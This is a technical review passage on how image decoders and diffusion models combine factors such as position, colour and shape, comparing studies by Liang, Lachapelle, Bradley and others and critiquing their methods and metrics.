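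| Code | g_xx | g_yy | g_xy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x, y) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (x + y, x − y) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (x + y, y) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| (x + y, x + y) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 32x + y | 1,024 | 1 | 32 | 0.97 |

Another problem is that the single latent in the last row, 32x + y, scores 0.97 because x has a much larger effect than y, even though changing either coordinate moves it along the same line. Dividing |g_xy| by √(g_xx g_yy) instead would give a score between 0 and 1, and the last two codes would both get 0.

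In the trained decoders, the factorisation score and the R² of a linear readout for x and y both fell gradually from layer to layer. The fall was sharper in shallow networks with scalar inputs, which have to expand two numbers into an image in only a few steps. The volume measure became more uneven with depth, especially inside the withheld square. The fully connected decoders distorted that region in the opposite direction from the convolutional ones, and their factorisation score fell further.

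The researchers suggest that the hole in the training data causes this distortion, because the layers have to turn a complete square of inputs into a set of images with a gap. But the training images don't require a gap in the output, since the correct rendering process fits them perfectly without one.

Re-entanglement is also less well supported than superposition as an explanation of the extra spots. A correctly drawn spot scores 1 at the output because the pixel changes from a sideways step and a vertical step are perpendicular. A cross made of two full stripes is the wrong image but scores 1 for the same reason, so the score can be perfect when the decoder just adds a picture for x to a picture for y. In the rotated-digit experiment, the decoder superposed images even though a UMAP visualisation of its layers showed no obvious distortion, but such plots are weak evidence about geometry.

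Pokel and Grewe found that the ratio of error inside the square to error outside it rose as they made their convolutional decoder deeper. They take this as a sign of growing entanglement, but the ratio would also rise if deeper networks just fitted the training positions better. If the error outside the square halves and the error inside stays the same, the ratio doubles.

### Giving each coordinate its own picture

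Liang, Qian and colleagues repaired the decoder in two ways. The first changes its architecture by giving every column and every row its own learned 28 by 28 picture, called an embedding, for a total of 56. To draw a spot at (14, 15), the network looks up the pictures for column 14 and row 15, stacks them, and passes them to convolutional layers that produce the image.

This architecture did not fix the problem without two penalties on the embeddings. The researchers wrote each embedding as a sum of simple patterns,

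W = Σₙ λₙ **v**ₙ**u**ₙᵀ,

where **v**ₙ gives the pattern's profile down the rows, **u**ₙ gives its profile across the columns, and λₙ is its strength. One penalty is the entropy of the shares λₙ² / Σλₘ². It is 0 if a single pattern does all the work and 0.33 if two patterns have strengths 3 and 1, so it favours embeddings built from few patterns. The other penalty is the variance of the numbers within each **v**ₙ and **u**ₙ, which favours flat profiles.

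| Penalties | Error on training positions | Error on withheld positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | lowest | highest |
| Entropy only | not singled out | slightly lower than with none |
| Variance only | higher | much lower than with none |
| Both | low | lowest |

With both penalties, the embeddings developed bands along the rows or columns, and the decoder also worked when the withheld square was in a corner. The volume measure became much more even.

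The structure of the embeddings probably explains why the variance penalty mattered more. The picture for column 14 should be a full vertical stripe, but the training spots in that column leave a gap from row 11 to row 18. A stripe with a gap is still a single pattern, with one profile down the rows and one across the columns, so the entropy penalty does not encourage filling the gap. The variance penalty does, because it is lower for a flat profile down the rows than for one that drops to zero in the middle.

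The repair relies on the image axes matching the factors. A vertical or horizontal stripe can be built from one simple pattern, but a diagonal stripe needs nearly as many as the image has rows. If the factors were positions along the two diagonals, the entropy penalty would push the model away from the right embeddings.

Pokel and Grewe instead let the network assemble a new weight matrix for every input. Each layer of their Vector Network stores a library of rank-one matrices **u**ᵢ**s**ᵢᵀ and searches for a small set whose weighted sum suits the current input. This decoder kept its error low across the whole canvas, including the withheld square. A decoder they factorised by hand behaved more predictably there than the convolutional one, but was less accurate overall.

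### Teaching with stripes

The second fix by Liang, Qian and colleagues keeps the decoder unchanged and adds images of single stripes to its training set, with the missing coordinate set to −1 in each. A canvas N pixels wide needs 2N of these images.

After training on stripes alone, the decoder could draw a cross at any requested position, although it had never seen two stripes meet. When the researchers added spots from outside a withheld corner to the training data, the crosses inside the corner gradually turned into proper spots. In a network trained with stripes and 50 spots, units in the first layer responded to whole stripes, while units in later layers responded only where stripes crossed. The network seems to have added two stripes and then kept their intersection.

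The researchers also measured how many training images the decoder needed to place x and y correctly 90% of the time.

| Training images | Growth with image width N | Effect of doubling N |
|---|---|---|
| Spots only | about N³ | eight times as many |
| Stripes, with or without some spots | about N | twice as many |

For proper spots, the mixed set contained about 7N spots and 2N stripes, which makes 252 images when N is 28.

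The difference is large, but the cubic rate is better read as a fit to the sizes tested than as a general law. A canvas has only N² whole-pixel positions, so the number of distinct training spots needed can keep growing as N³ only if the positions also become more closely spaced. A decoder can also pass the test by drawing two crossing stripes instead of a spot. The images show dark shapes on a light background, and the test takes the darkest pixel as the object's position, which for a cross is where its arms meet.

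Stripes may help simply because they light up pixels inside the square, rather than because they isolate the factors. When training contains only spots outside the square, the pixels in the middle of the square are almost blank in every image. In the example above, the pixel at (14, 15) never gets more than about 2% of a spot's brightness, so the decoder has no example of what should appear there. Stripes run through the square and supply such examples, and the smooth embeddings extend into it too. A useful control would add images that fill the square without isolating either coordinate, such as diagonal stripes.

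An architecture that treats all locations alike might not need those examples. The convolutional decoder here has to learn separately how its inputs affect each part of the first coarse grid before its shared filters can help. The spatial broadcast decoder in Montero and colleagues' experiments does not have to, which may be why it could draw circles in the empty middle of the canvas. Separate inputs can therefore be enough when the architecture already suits the factors.

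### Why diffusion models seemed to do better

A year earlier, two of the same researchers, Qiyao Liang and Ila Fiete, and other colleagues had concluded that diffusion models compose well but interpolate poorly. The two studies' conclusions conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tested different things.

| | Diffusion study, 2024 | Decoder study, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | U-Net with attention, which receives the position at every block and refines the image over many steps | Small decoder, which receives the position once and draws in one pass |
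| Main test images | Crosses | Spots |
| Main withheld region | Strips, so some values are unseen | A square, so every value is familiar |
| Missing coordinate of a stripe | A position beyond the visible canvas | Always −1 |
| Result of training on stripes alone | Often one stripe, with the other missing | Both stripes, forming a cross |

The type of image probably matters most. When Liang and colleagues withheld a square, their diffusion models lost accuracy on spots as the square grew, especially when it was in a corner, but accuracy on crosses stayed high at every size and position they tested. So both kinds of network have trouble on the task that the two studies share. The good results for composition came mostly from crosses, which are sums of stripes, or from models that had also trained on stripes.

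The scoring may have made diffusion models seem better at placing spots than they were. If the program found several spots in an image, it used their centre of mass as the position. If a model asked for a spot at (16, 16) drew four, at (16, 12), (16, 20), (12, 16) and (20, 16), the program would count the image as correct because their centre of mass is (16, 16). For a target in a corner, the remembered spots would lie on only two sides of the target, so their centre of mass would be wrong. This could account for part of the gap between central and corner squares, if the trained diffusion models superposed images as the decoders did. An earlier paper by Liang and colleagues reported several misplaced spots, but mainly early in training.

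The U-Net may still have an advantage. Every block receives the coordinates again, so later blocks don't depend on earlier ones to keep the coordinates separate. The diffusion models were also trained on many more positions. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

The studies may have reached opposite results from training on stripes alone because they labelled the missing coordinate differently. In a one-hot or local-bump encoding, a missing coordinate labelled −1 lies outside the canvas and activates few or no inputs. An input with both coordinates is then roughly the sum of two inputs seen in training, so a network that responds additively will draw both stripes. In the diffusion study, the missing coordinate had an ordinary positional encoding for a place just outside the canvas. The model could therefore learn to draw one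 stripe whenever the other coordinate was out of range, without learning what to do when both were in range.

### From spots to ordinary images

These results all come from one shape on a blank background, with two factors that work in the same way. Liang, Qian and colleagues present their repairs as promising directions and do not claim that they would work everywhere. They propose testing on standard disentanglement datasets and with larger models next.

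Both repairs would be hard to transfer directly to factors such as size and rotation, because they need a picture of one factor without the others. A stripe can show a column alone, but there is no obvious way to picture size without a shape, or rotation without an object to rotate. A designer might get closer by varying one factor at a time over a few fixed backgrounds, but those images would still contain particular values of the other factors.

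The basic failure seems to extend beyond spots. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) tested a diffusion model that receives its instructions through cross-attention, as text-to-image models do. Replacing its instruction encoder with one that better separated the concepts improved accuracy on new combinations only marginally, and longer training did not help.

Anyone who wants to use separated latents for generation should therefore test the decoder on its own. If the true factor values are available, one can train a decoder directly on them, leave out a block of combinations, and inspect the images it generates for those combinations. Average pixel error does not show whether the decoder moved the object, blurred it or produced several copies of it, and only the copies point to superposition.

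## When diffusion and other image generators combine factors correctly

A decoder that adds up remembered images draws new spots wrongly. The same addition would give the right answer if each image really were a sum of one part per factor. Suppose g(x, y) = f₁(x) + f₂(y), where f₁ is a picture that depends only on x and f₂ is a picture that depends only on y. Three images then determine the image for an unseen combination (a, d):

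g(a, d) = g(a, b) + g(c, d) − g(c, b).

The parts for b and c cancel, which leaves f₁(a) + f₂(d).

A cross is the sum of a vertical stripe and a horizontal one, so the rule works for crosses. Adding the cross at column 5, row 8 to the cross at column 20, row 25 gives four stripes. Subtracting the cross at column 20, row 8 removes two of them and leaves a cross at column 5, row 25. The same calculation with spots at those positions gives bright spots at (5, 8) and (20, 25), a negative spot at (20, 8) and nothing at (5, 25). Each bright spot shares one coordinate with the requested position, like the extra spots that Liang, Qian and colleagues' decoders produced.

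The rule also shows which combinations the training set needs. We can draw a point for each of the 32 columns and 32 rows, and a line between a column and a row whenever training includes that pair. If a path of lines connects an unseen pair's column to its row, we can calculate its image by alternately adding and subtracting the images along the path. Connecting all 64 points takes at least 63 lines, so 63 crosses could be enough to predict all 1,024. For example, one full row and one full column would be enough. If training included only the 32 crosses on the diagonal, each column would connect to just one row, and we couldn't calculate the image for any unseen pair.

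A spot is the product of two stripes, so in theory the rule works for spots if we multiply and divide brightness instead of adding and subtracting it. In practice, with σ = 1, a spot's brightness rounds to 0 in an ordinary 8-bit image at five or more pixels from its centre. All three spots then have brightness 0 at (5, 25), and the calculation becomes 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined.

### Decoders that add one picture per part

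In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) use a decoder that divides the latents into blocks, turns each block into its own image and adds the images together. They prove that if this decoder and its encoder reconstruct the training images perfectly, each learned block matches one true block of factors. Only the order of the blocks and the coordinates within each block may differ. The decoder then also correctly generates every new combination of block values seen in training. The factors can be correlated and don't need labels.

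The proof needs several assumptions:

- The true rendering process is a smooth, invertible sum over the same blocks, and the model has the right number of latents.
- Each block affects the image in a sufficiently nonlinear way. If the image were a linear function of the factors, any linear mixture of the latents would fit equally well.
- The picture for each block determines that block's values.
- The training values form one connected region with some thickness. A narrow band along the diagonal would qualify, but a line would not.

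To test the result, Lachapelle and colleagues trained models on images of two balls that moved up and down, leaving out every image with both balls in the upper half. On the omitted images, the additive model's codes had a Spearman MCC of 0.90, compared with 0.74 for a model with an ordinary decoder. Both models reconstructed the training images well, but only the additive decoder could generate images with both balls in the upper half.

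An additive decoder cannot represent one ball hiding another, so the researchers removed such images from the experiment in which the balls moved in two dimensions. Each ball's horizontal and vertical positions formed a single block. The guarantee therefore covers new combinations of the two balls' positions, but not a new combination of column and row for one ball. It helps explain how a generator can recombine objects, but it does not solve the spot problem.

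### How much interaction the theory allows

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, extend this result to parts that interact slightly. They measure the interaction by the derivatives of the image f with respect to both zᵢ and zⱼ, where the two latents belong to different parts.

| Highest order of interaction | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No pixel responds to both latents at once | Floor hue and wall hue |
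| 1 | ∂²f/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = 0 | Crossed stripes |
| 2 | Every third derivative that involves both latents is 0 | f₁(x) + f₂(y) + **k**xy, with **k** a fixed picture |

They prove for orders up to 2 that a decoder which separates the parts on the training images also draws new combinations correctly. This requires both the decoder and the true rendering process to stay within the limit everywhere, including outside the training region. The proof works because parts can then interact only through a polynomial of limited degree, and a polynomial's values in a small region determine it everywhere. The spot satisfies no such limit because its brightness has nonzero mixed derivatives of every order.

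Brady and colleagues also prove that an autoencoder can find the parts without labels, if latents within a part interact more strongly than latents in different parts. By this standard, a spot's column and row belong to the same part. This fits Montero and colleagues' results, in which models combined floor and wall hues correctly but failed on shape and position.

Their experiments tested whether a model separates objects, not whether it draws new combinations. They trained a transformer autoencoder with the usual VAE penalty on information and a penalty on pixels that depend on several parts of the representation at once. On simple scenes, the share of each pixel's sensitivity that belonged to its most influential part rose from 57% to 95%. Most of this gain came from the information penalty, which alone raised the share to 93%. On scenes with shadows and reflections, a decoder that draws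 every object separately scored 95%, against 84% for the penalised model, but it failed to draw the reflections.

### Sums in networks without these restrictions

Given a new pair of components, the kernel models of Lippl and Stachenfeld can only output a sum of two values, one for each component. That sum can be too small even when the correct answer is also a sum of this kind.

In their example, each of two components has a hidden value from −4 to 4, and the model has to output the total. Training includes every pair in which at least one component has one of p chosen values. If those values average zero, the model's answer for a new pair is the correct total multiplied by

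m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S is the share of the model's representation that encodes each component by itself. The remaining share, 1 − 2S, encodes the specific pair. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 0.67, so the model gives 4 when the correct total is 6. Raising p to 3 increases m to 0.86.

Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. During training, part of each answer comes to depend on the specific pair, and that part is missing when the pair is new. The same shrinkage appeared in convolutional networks tested on pairs of handwritten digits, and in residual networks and vision transformers tested on pairs of photographs. In the convolutional networks, the shrinkage was stronger when the digits were closer together, which made the network encode them more as a pair. All these networks output a single number, so the results are only indirect evidence about image generators.

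With three factors, the sum can also include a value for any pair of components that occurred together in training. This may be why Camposampiero and colleagues' networks did much worse on new combinations when the pairs of values in those combinations were also missing from training.

### Continuous and discrete training targets

In 2023, Maya Okawa and others introduced a simple test of whether diffusion models can combine familiar properties, using images of circles or triangles that are red or blue and large or small. They found that a model's ability to combine properties emerges as the product of its abilities on each one. For example, a model that gets each of three properties right half the time, independently, gets all three right only 12.5% of the time. Success on combinations can therefore appear suddenly even while accuracy on each property improves gradually.

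*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* uses this test to compare training objectives. The training set contains large red circles and the three combinations that differ from them in one property. These four are the fewest combinations that would determine all eight if each image were a sum of separate contributions from size, colour and shape. Three of the missing combinations differ from their nearest training example in one property, and the fourth, a small blue triangle, differs in two. Separate classifiers, trained on all eight combinations, check whether a generated image has the requested properties.

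The main comparison is between DiT, a diffusion transformer that predicts continuous values, and MaskGIT, which divides an image into discrete tokens and predicts hidden ones by choosing from a fixed list. The table shows the percentage of images with all three properties correct.

| Model and instructions | Training combinations | One property away | Two properties away |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, factor values | 97.3 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
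| DiT, text | 74.2 | 71.4 | 48.4 |
| DiT, text with some properties missing | 76.6 | 62.5 | 1.6 |
| MaskGIT, factor values | 85.6 | 52.4 | 0.7 |
| Token-by-token model, continuous | 90.2 | 64.1 | 46.9 |
| Token-by-token model, discrete | 86.7 | 38.5 | 6.2 |

MaskGIT's 0.7% is far below the 12.5% that random choices would give, so it must have been generating other combinations instead. Changing its learning rate, depth, batch size or training time did not help. The researchers also tested models that combine features of DiT and MaskGIT. Neither hiding parts of the image during training nor compressing the images with a discrete tokeniser prevented composition. Replacing the choice among tokens with a prediction of continuous values gave the largest improvement.

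This is good evidence that the kind of target matters, but it does not explain why. Changing the target also changed the model's input from discrete tokens to continuous values, so the experiments cannot separate the two effects. The researchers suggest that continuous targets make it easier for a network to keep factors separate, but they could not verify this. Adding a continuous auxiliary loss to MaskGIT improved how it handled new combinations, but it still did worse than the continuous models.

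The advantage was less clear on photographs of faces. The researchers generated 100 images of a combination two properties away from training and found the most similar real photograph for each. That photograph had the requested combination for 27% of DiT's images and 21% of MaskGIT's, a difference that could be due to chance with so few images. Using the five most similar photographs instead gave a larger gap, 36% against 16%. On driving videos with unseen combinations of time of day and turning direction, the continuous model scored 47% and 43%, while the discrete one scored 18% and 14%, close to the chance level of 17%.

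Instructions also have to give the exact value of every factor. When the researchers replaced exact hues and sizes with two-way labels, DiT's results on new combinations became less stable. Hiding each factor's label 10% of the time usually made composition fail. One possible reason is that every triangle in the training set is large and red, so whenever the colour label is missing, the model can learn that "triangle" means red. When trained with incomplete labels, DiT sometimes drew a large red triangle when asked for a blue one.

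DiT's success also shows that composition can work even when an image is not a sum of separate contributions from each factor. A shape's colour, outline and size jointly determine the same pixels, yet DiT combined them almost perfectly. However, each factor had only two labelled values and the classifiers checked only the general category, so this was an easier task than placing a spot within one pixel of an unseen position.

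### Adding scores instead of images

Some methods build a new combination from several distributions, which can come from separate diffusion models or from one model with different instructions. They use the score of a distribution, ∇ log p(**x**), which is the direction in which small pixel changes make an image more probable. A network trained to remove noise estimates this score at every noise level. To combine conditions 1 and 2, the sampler follows

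∇ log p₁(**x**) + ∇ log p₂(**x**) − ∇ log p_b(**x**),

where p_b is a reference distribution, or background.

This is the three-image rule applied to log-probabilities. Adding log-probabilities favours images that are probable under both conditions, so combining "column 5" with "row 25" can produce a single spot, whereas adding the images themselves would overlay them. But if p_b covers all the training images and none has a spot at (5, 25), all three probabilities are 0 for an image with a spot there, and the formula again gives 0 × 0 / 0.

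*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) gives assumptions under which combining exact scores produces a "projective composition", meaning that the result matches each source in the features taken from that source. Each condition must control its own set of pixels, and these sets must not overlap. Outside its set, each condition's distribution must match the background distribution. The sets must also vary independently. An ordinary diffusion sampler then draws each set of pixels as its condition requires.

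To test this, they trained models on scenes with one object at a given location, then combined the scores for up to nine locations. With an empty scene as the background, the method placed several objects correctly but got worse as the number increased, partly because objects cast shadows and hide one another. With scenes containing one randomly placed object as the background, it failed, often drawing no objects. An image with two objects has zero probability under all these distributions, so the formula is undefined for the images the user wants.

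The background can sometimes contain other objects. When the training scenes contained one to five objects, using all the scenes as the background worked fairly well, and the method could draw more than five objects, though with some artefacts. In these cluttered scenes, the other objects act roughly like an independent background.

The conditions may hold for abstract features, such as style and content, rather than for pixels. The formula then still defines the right distribution, but an ordinary diffusion sampler may not reach it. For example, Bradley and colleagues found that yellow combined well with blue, cyan and magenta, but not with red, green, brown or grey. Yellow differs from the grey background mainly in the blue channel, which the three colours that worked leave close to its background level. The theory allows all these pairs, but even more advanced samplers failed on the difficult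 ones.

Wang and colleagues combine latents additively within a single diffusion model. At every denoising step, the model makes a separate prediction from each latent and averages the predictions. The final image need not be a sum of separate contributions from each latent, because each step starts from an image that all the latents have already influenced.

### Training the scores to add up

Combining scores requires the attributes to be independent given the image. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, found that ordinary diffusion models violate this even when training includes every combination equally often. They add a penalty for pairs of attributes i and j:

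E‖∇ log p(**x** | i, j) − ∇ log p(**x** | i) − ∇ log p(**x** | j) + ∇ log p(**x**)‖².

The penalty is 0 when the score for the pair equals the sum of the separate scores minus the score without instructions. The table shows the percentage of images that had the requested attributes when the researchers combined separate scores.

| Images | Combinations in training | Ordinary model | CoInD |
|---|---|---|---|
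| Coloured digits | All, equally common | 98.2 | 99.99 |
| Coloured digits | All, unequally common | 86.1 | 99.95 |
| Coloured digits | Some missing | 7.4 | 52.4 |
| Shapes3D | All | 83.8 | 95.3 |
| Shapes3D | Only those along the edges from one corner of the factor space | 51.6 | 91.1 |
| Faces | All except smiling men | 10.6 | 8.8 |

The penalty works very well when the training data includes every combination of factors, and it helps considerably on simple images when some combinations are missing. It uses only combinations from the training data, so its effect on the missing combinations depends on how the network generalises.

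The results on faces are mixed, although Gaudi and colleagues present CoInD as the best method there. When they combined the scores for "smiling" and "male", CoInD was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model and much less accurate than a method that trains a separate model for each attribute, which reached 24.2%. CoInD's faces were more realistic than the ordinary model's, with a Fréchet inception distance of 43.8 against 95.4 (lower is better). CoInD was also more accurate than the ordinary model, at 8.6% against 2.5%, when the researchers asked for "smiling male" directly instead of adding separate scores. Giving the smile score more weight made the smiles easier to detect.

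### Exact scores and learned scores

Even if the conditions for combining scores hold, the model still has to estimate those scores from data, which introduces error. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) separates this error from the error that the sampling method introduces. Their simplest test uses two-dimensional Gaussians, for which they can calculate the exact scores.

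In the hard version, one source has variance 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, the other has the reverse, and the background has variance 1 in both directions. The combination p₁p₂/p_b is a Gaussian with variance 10 in both directions. About 10% of its samples have both coordinates more than 3.16 from the centre, compared with 0.05% of samples from either source and almost none from the background. The model therefore has to use scores from regions where it saw very little training data. In the easy version, the background has variance 10 in both directions and the combination has variance 1, so the training data cover the combination well.

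The table gives the sliced Wasserstein distance between the generated samples and the target, where lower is better. The correction, called a Feynman–Kac corrector, runs many samples in parallel (256 here), repeatedly copying those with high weights and discarding those with low weights.

| Target | Correction | 100 training samples | 1,000 | 10,000 | Exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the training region | No | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
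| Inside the training region | Yes | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Outside the training region | No | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Outside the training region | Yes | 3.51 | 3.64 | 2.82 | 0.11 |

The exact scores work in both cases. Their distance is about three times as large for the outside target, but that target is also about three times as wide, so random variation between samples can explain the difference. With learned scores and no correction, the distance outside the training region is 0.39 even with 10,000 training samples. This error is clear, but it shrinks with more training data. Adding the correction makes the error about seven times as large.

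The correction is unnecessary in this example because the sources meet Bradley and colleagues' conditions. With exact scores, all the samples keep equal weights, but with learned scores, the weights reflect only estimation errors, which then determine how often the corrector copies each sample. When the sources did not meet the conditions, the correction reduced the distance outside the training region from 0.64 to 0.08 with exact scores, but still increased it from 0.85 to 2.83 with scores learned from 10,000 samples.

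Exact scores were not always enough. In a harder test with mixtures of Gaussians, the distance outside the training region was 2.67 with learned scores and still 1.47 with exact scores and 256 samples. Both the learned scores and the sampling method therefore contributed to the failure.

Soiffer and colleagues also combined images of rooms containing a couch with images of rooms containing a painting or a coffee table. When the training data contained enough rooms with both objects, the method usually produced both, with some help from the correction. When such rooms were rare, the results often showed only the couch or only the painting, and never showed a couch and a coffee table together.

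The missing objects are weak evidence of failure because of how the researchers set up the rare case. The background is 95% empty rooms, plus 1.67% each of rooms with only a couch, only the other object, and both. In each source, 95% of rooms contain only that source's object, and each of the other three kinds makes up 1.67%. Applying p₁p₂/p_b to these percentages puts about 99% of the combined distribution on rooms with only one object, although the paper describes the target as almost entirely rooms with both. If the four kinds of room do not overlap, a correct sampler would also usually draw only one object. The warped furniture in the samples is better evidence that the learned scores were poor.

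### Large text-to-image models

Bradley and colleagues also give a few examples from SDXL, a text-to-image model from 2023. Combining the scores for "photo of a dog" and "photo, with red hat" gave a dog in a red hat. Combining "photo of a dog" and "photo of a horse" gave an unexpected result, because both prompts determine the main subject. They then combined a model adapted to photographs of one dog with the style of oil paintings. These examples fit the theory but do not show how often the method works, and newer models may behave differently.

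Testing composition properly is harder at this scale because researchers rarely know which combinations the training images contained. A model that draws a dog in a red hat may have seen thousands of such images. Text prompts also give less information than the inputs in the small tests, because "red" covers many hues and most captions mention only some of an image's properties. In the tests with simple shapes, both kinds of missing information made new combinations less reliable.

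### Conditions that favour correct combinations

| Condition | Evidence | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training covers each factor's full range | Liang and colleagues' diffusion models misplaced coordinates from a missing strip, and no model that Camposampiero and colleagues tested could handle unseen values | Narrow gaps are easier because the neighbouring images overlap |
| Training includes enough connected combinations | For images that are sums, connected combinations determine all the others. On coloured digits, Gaudi and colleagues' ordinary model fell from 98.2% to 7.4% when some combinations were missing | DiT needed only four of eight combinations of simple shapes, but small decoders failed on spots after seeing most positions |
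| Factors interact weakly in the image | Lachapelle and colleagues' additive model reached an MCC of 0.90 on missing combinations, against 0.74 for an ordinary one | The condition is not necessary, since DiT combined the colour, shape and size of one object |
| Instructions keep each factor's value | DiT's accuracy two properties away from training fell from 96.9% with factor values to 48.4% with text and 1.6% with incomplete text | The exact figures come from one dataset of simple shapes, and text also lowered accuracy on familiar combinations |
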